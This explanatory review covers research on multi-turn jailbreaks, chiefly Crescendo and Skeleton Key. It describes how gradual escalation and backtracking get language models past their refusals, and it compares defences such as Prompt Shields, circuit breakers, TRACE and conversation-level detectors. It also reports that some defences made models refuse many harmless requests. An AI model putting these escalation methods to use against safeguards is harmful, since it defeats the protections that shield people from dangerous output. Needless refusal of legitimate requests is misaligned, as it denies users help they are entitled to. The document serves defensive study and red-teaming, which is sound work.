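Russinovich considers susceptibility to jailbreaks inherent in today's language models and says "it can't be fixed". Microsoft therefore recommends several layers of protection. The first is Prompt Shields, an Azure service that detects and blocks jailbreak inputs, which Microsoft updated to recognise Skeleton Key. The service is on by default for models that Azure hosts from its catalogue, and Microsoft advises customers to choose the strictest setting. A stricter setting will usually block more innocent messages as well as more jailbreaks, but the post includes no figures for either.

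Microsoft also advises developers to use the system message to tell the model to prevent attempts to undermine its safety rules. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such instructions are not enough for small models. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered Skeleton Key's average success rate from 53.4% to 39.5%, but made no difference on Qwen. Adding a few examples of refusals, chosen to match the incoming prompt, lowered the average to 20.4%.

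The other layers Microsoft recommends are an output filter and abuse monitoring, which looks for repeated misuse. Like AI Watchdog, abuse monitoring uses a separate AI system. It may identify someone who keeps rewording a request to get past the other layers, though possibly after one version has worked.

Microsoft also updated the language model technology behind its Copilot assistants, again without saying what it had changed or publishing test results. It added Skeleton Key to PyRIT so customers can measure how often the attack gets through their own combination of model, system message and filters.

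## After disclosure: why Crescendo works and which defences stop it

Microsoft's 2024 paper showed that Crescendo worked but only partly explained why. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, published a year later, Bullwinkel and a larger Microsoft team that again included Russinovich and Salem tested whether a target model's internal activity distinguishes the end of a Crescendo conversation from harmless text.

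### The same answer, with and without the conversation

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the version of Llama 3 the team studied. It revises these numbers layer by layer to reflect the surrounding text, so the same word has different numbers in different contexts. Researchers can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to detect a property of the text from the numbers alone.

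Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones, using 2,400 of each. Each exchange had one request and one answer. The probes' accuracy on held-back data was 99.7% for the ordinary model and 99.9% for a version with circuit breakers. Accuracy on new answers may be slightly lower, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token, so parts of one answer could appear in both the training and test data.

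The team then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand and kept the final, harmful answer from each. They gave the model each answer with only the question before it, then added earlier exchanges one at a time until the whole conversation was included. As they added exchanges, the probes generally marked less of the answer as harmful. The biggest drop usually came with the first added exchange, although an attack about converting a firearm did not fit this pattern. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the share marked as harmful rose considerably.

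The answer was identical each time, so the context must have caused the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because no question in the conversation is openly harmful, the model's internal activity stays close to its pattern for harmless text and never triggers a refusal. By the last question, the model has enough context to write the forbidden answer.

The researchers caution that the probes may be detecting something other than the model's representation of harm. The probes were trained only on single exchanges, so a long conversation might lower their scores just because it is unfamiliar. Putting an unrelated harmless conversation before the same harmful answer could test this, but the researchers did not run that comparison. The sample was also small, with only five conversations, all of them successful attacks.

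### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a 2024 defence that changes a model's internal activity directly. Developers retrain the model on harmful text until its representations of that text no longer resemble the original model's. The training pushes their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely their directions match, towards zero. Harmless examples in the training help preserve the model's other abilities. When a circuit breaker takes effect, the answer can become nonsense.

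Bullwinkel and colleagues used PyRIT to run 20 automated Crescendo attacks for each of ten harmful goals, with a language model as the judge. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the ordinary model and 54.2% on the one with circuit breakers. Results varied widely by goal. The rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for a petrol bomb manual but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for the firearm conversion, quite possibly by chance. With 20 attacks per goal, each goal's rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not, so the researchers appear to have excluded some runs.

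By contrast, the paper that introduced circuit breakers reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that were not in the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues take the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% as a sign that the defence does not carry over well to multi-turn attacks. They may be right, but the two figures come from different tests. The Microsoft team used its own goals and success criteria, allowed each Crescendo attempt up to ten turns and ten backtracks, and ran no single-turn jailbreaks on the same goals. It is fairer to compare the team's own two models, where circuit breakers lowered Crescendo's success rate by only ten percentage points.

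### Whether the model follows its own lead

Russinovich and colleagues originally attributed Crescendo's success partly to the weight models give to their own earlier text. The 2025 study tested this explanation in two ways.

First, the researchers removed the labels marking which parts of the conversation the model had written, so the whole history appeared as one user message. The probes' results were almost identical and the attack generally still worked, so the model did not seem to treat its own words differently from the user's.

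Second, they hid the model's earlier answers from it while it processed the final one. In some conversations, including one about methamphetamine, the probes then marked more of the final answer as harmful. In others the change was much smaller, and the researchers suspect the user's questions were the main influence there.

These results narrow the original explanation. The content of the conversation matters, but it makes little difference whether the model or the user appears to have written it. The earlier profanity experiment is compatible with this because it varied the conversation's content but not its apparent author. The attacker still needs the model's answers because they supply the harmful detail. To use the one-message version from the start, an attacker would have to write those answers themselves, so Bullwinkel and colleagues do not consider it a practical jailbreak.

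### Reminders and reasoning

If harmless-looking questions keep a model from recognising harm, a simple remedy is to remind it to check. In the Crescendo paper, Russinovich and colleagues tested two defences of this kind, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, which add text before and after each user message telling the model to put safety first. They ran Crescendomation against GPT-4 with each defence in place, using their 15 tasks, with GPT-4 also as the judge.

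Both defences lowered the success rate on some of the harder tasks, such as a recipe for a toxin and a sexually explicit scene. They had little effect on the election article, the climate article or the knife fight. More persistent attacks also did better. After the researchers raised the limits on rounds and backtracks from 10 to 20, Crescendomation obtained a drug recipe despite Self-Reminder.

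In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. The study of internal activity, which they co-wrote, cites two other defences designed to stop these jailbreaks, so their claim was too sweeping if they meant that nobody had proposed any. They may have meant that no others worked well enough.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to examine the direction of the conversation before each answer. The model first lists any signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then argues for an innocent reading and a hostile one, scores both, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse. The training data included Crescendo conversations.

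The researchers tested TRACE and several other defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using 120 harmful goals kept out of the training data. Each goal apparently got one Crescendo conversation, and GPT-5.2 helped judge the results. The researchers also measured how often each version fully answered harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Defence | Crescendo success rate | Harmless requests answered fully |
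|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted for conversations | 49.1% | 90.3% |
| X-Guard, trained on multi-turn attacks | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Self-Reminder, adapted for conversations | 25.8% | 61.1% |
| TRACE | 14.2% | 93.3% |
| STAIR, trained to reason about safety | 10.0% | 53.1% |

Self-Reminder blocked many attacks, but the model also stopped giving full answers to about a third of the harmless requests it had previously answered. STAIR was the best at stopping Crescendo, even though its designers built it for single prompts, but it led the model to refuse even more harmless requests. A defence can therefore resist Crescendo without analysing the conversation, by making the model more cautious about sensitive subjects in general. TRACE, by contrast, stopped most attacks while remaining about as helpful as the undefended model.

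TRACE also did fairly well against two multi-turn attacks that were not in its training, which succeeded on 20.0% and 19.2% of goals. The same training reduced Crescendo's success on another small model, Qwen3 8B, from 89.2% to 14.2%. But the harmless requests in the table were single prompts, so they do not measure how often TRACE would wrongly refuse someone in a long conversation about a sensitive subject. The extra reasoning averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations, which makes every answer slower and more expensive. Miah and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the list of warning signs could write messages to avoid them.

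### Detectors for whole conversations

Detectors leave the target model unchanged and try to recognise an attack from the messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) adapted GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's message with a short agreeing reply and calculates the gradient, which indicates how the model's parameters would need to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe flags messages whose gradients resemble theirs.

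The researchers compared 149 successful Crescendo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They measured how often the detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, where 50% is chance. The result was 50% when the detector scored one user message at a time and 31% when it scored three together. For multi-turn attacks written by people, the figures were 81% and 76%.

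So the longer view made Crescendo look safer than ordinary conversation. Sheta and colleagues attribute this partly to Crescendo's neutral, formal questions, whereas real users can be emotional or ask about sensitive subjects. Including the harmless early questions also dilutes any warning sign in the later ones. Above all, the detector examined only the user's messages, while most of the harmful content in a Crescendo attack is in the model's answers. Llama Guard 3 also did worse than chance when limited to user messages, but its developers designed it to check answers as well.

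The detector also raised many false alarms. The researchers set its threshold using artificial harmless conversations, of which it flagged 8.7%. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.9% of real harmless conversations. A company that tested such a filter only on artificial conversations could end up blocking most of its customers' harmless conversations.

A detector that examines both sides of the conversation did much better in a test by its developers (Hu, Salih and colleagues, *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026). They trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. It summarises each message separately, then compares the summaries and looks back at particular words where necessary. On 14,038 other conversations, it caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of safe conversations. Claude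 Opus 4.7, the best of the general-purpose models they tried as detectors, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

The comparison across messages seems to account for much of this. When the researchers averaged the message summaries instead, the detector caught only 75.6% of jailbreaks. But the test covered many kinds of attack, and the main results don't include a separate figure for Crescendo. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company, and the test included artificial conversations of types also in the training data, which would favour their detector over Claude.

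Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were jailbreaks, a detector with these error rates would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 2,800 harmless conversations. It would be better for triggering a closer check than for automatically blocking users.

Conversation length can also make a detector appear better than it is. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open models and tried to predict which would succeed from how the conversation moved between subjects. Their classifiers scored 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Almost all of this came from length, because successful attacks stopped after an average of 3.3 turns while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. When they compared only conversations cut to six turns, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.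 Both scores measure how well the classifiers separate successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from innocent conversations.

### How much comes from extra attempts

All this work treats multi-turn attacks as a distinct problem. A sceptic could reply that a longer conversation just gives the attacker more chances. Crescendo's 98% success rate on GPT-4, for example, is the share of tasks where at least one of ten runs succeeded, and each run allowed up to ten answers.

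Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repeating a request can be effective even without a jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 tries per request, a judge that looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, and a stricter judge did so for half of them. Trying different versions of an attack has a similar effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested PAIR on the small model Mistral 7B with nine combinations of settings. The best combination succeeded on 69% of requests, but at least one of the nine succeeded on 88%.

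Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of this objection for Crescendo in *MT-JailBench*. They first ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, with up to 50 interactions and each attack's usual retry rules. They then limited every attack to ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. They also checked how many successes remained when three automatic judges had to agree. The table gives Crescendo's results.

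| Target model | Usual rules, one judge | Limited attempts, one judge | Limited attempts, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.3% | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 57.9% | 45.9% |

The limit on attempts barely affected Crescendo, but it cut the success rates of some other attacks by as much as 36 percentage points. Requiring all three judges to agree affected Crescendo more, though still less than most of the other attacks. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% under this requirement, even without the limit on attempts. With both restrictions, Crescendo was the most successful of the five attacks on every model except GPT-5.

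This is good evidence that Crescendo does not depend on an unusually large number of attempts. A sceptic could still object that all five attacks were multi-turn and that even the limited version allowed ten interactions. A fair test would give a single-turn attack the same number of tries, with the same requests and judges. Crescendo's conversation history also still works when pasted into one message, which suggests that the attack does not depend on the number of messages. A conversation may mainly be a convenient way for the attacker to build up the necessary context.

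Learning from the target model's replies may matter more than the number of attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, gave an attacking model up to 15 tries at getting another model to break the rules of a task. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and in none when it could not. Crescendomation adapts to replies in a similar way, although these trials did not use Crescendo attacks.

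### Results on newer models

GPT-5 resisted Crescendo far better than the older models in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the attack still succeeded on 18.3% of requests under the strictest conditions. This figure is for the whole service, including OpenAI's additional safety classifiers, which may account for some of the resistance. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

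Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack, CrescendoX, by combining Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's methods for revising them and deciding when to start again. It beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 models, so its success rates should not be taken as Crescendo's. The results suggest that a model that resists the 2024 version may be less resistant to later variants.

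Jain and colleagues tested newer models, but with different attacks. Their 21 scenarios mostly involved leaking private information or following instructions hidden in material the model had to process. On the first try, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 tries, the rates rose to 7.9% for Claude, 9.5% for GPT and 16.8% for Gemini, so a test that stopped after one message would have missed nearly all of these failures.

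Each try in that test began a new session, so the target model had no record of the earlier ones. In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, the researchers let it keep the history, and the success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. When they also adapted the attacker's instructions to a continuing conversation, the rate fell to 14.8%. A record of earlier attempts helped the target model resist in these scenarios, but Crescendomation's backtracking removes much of that benefit.
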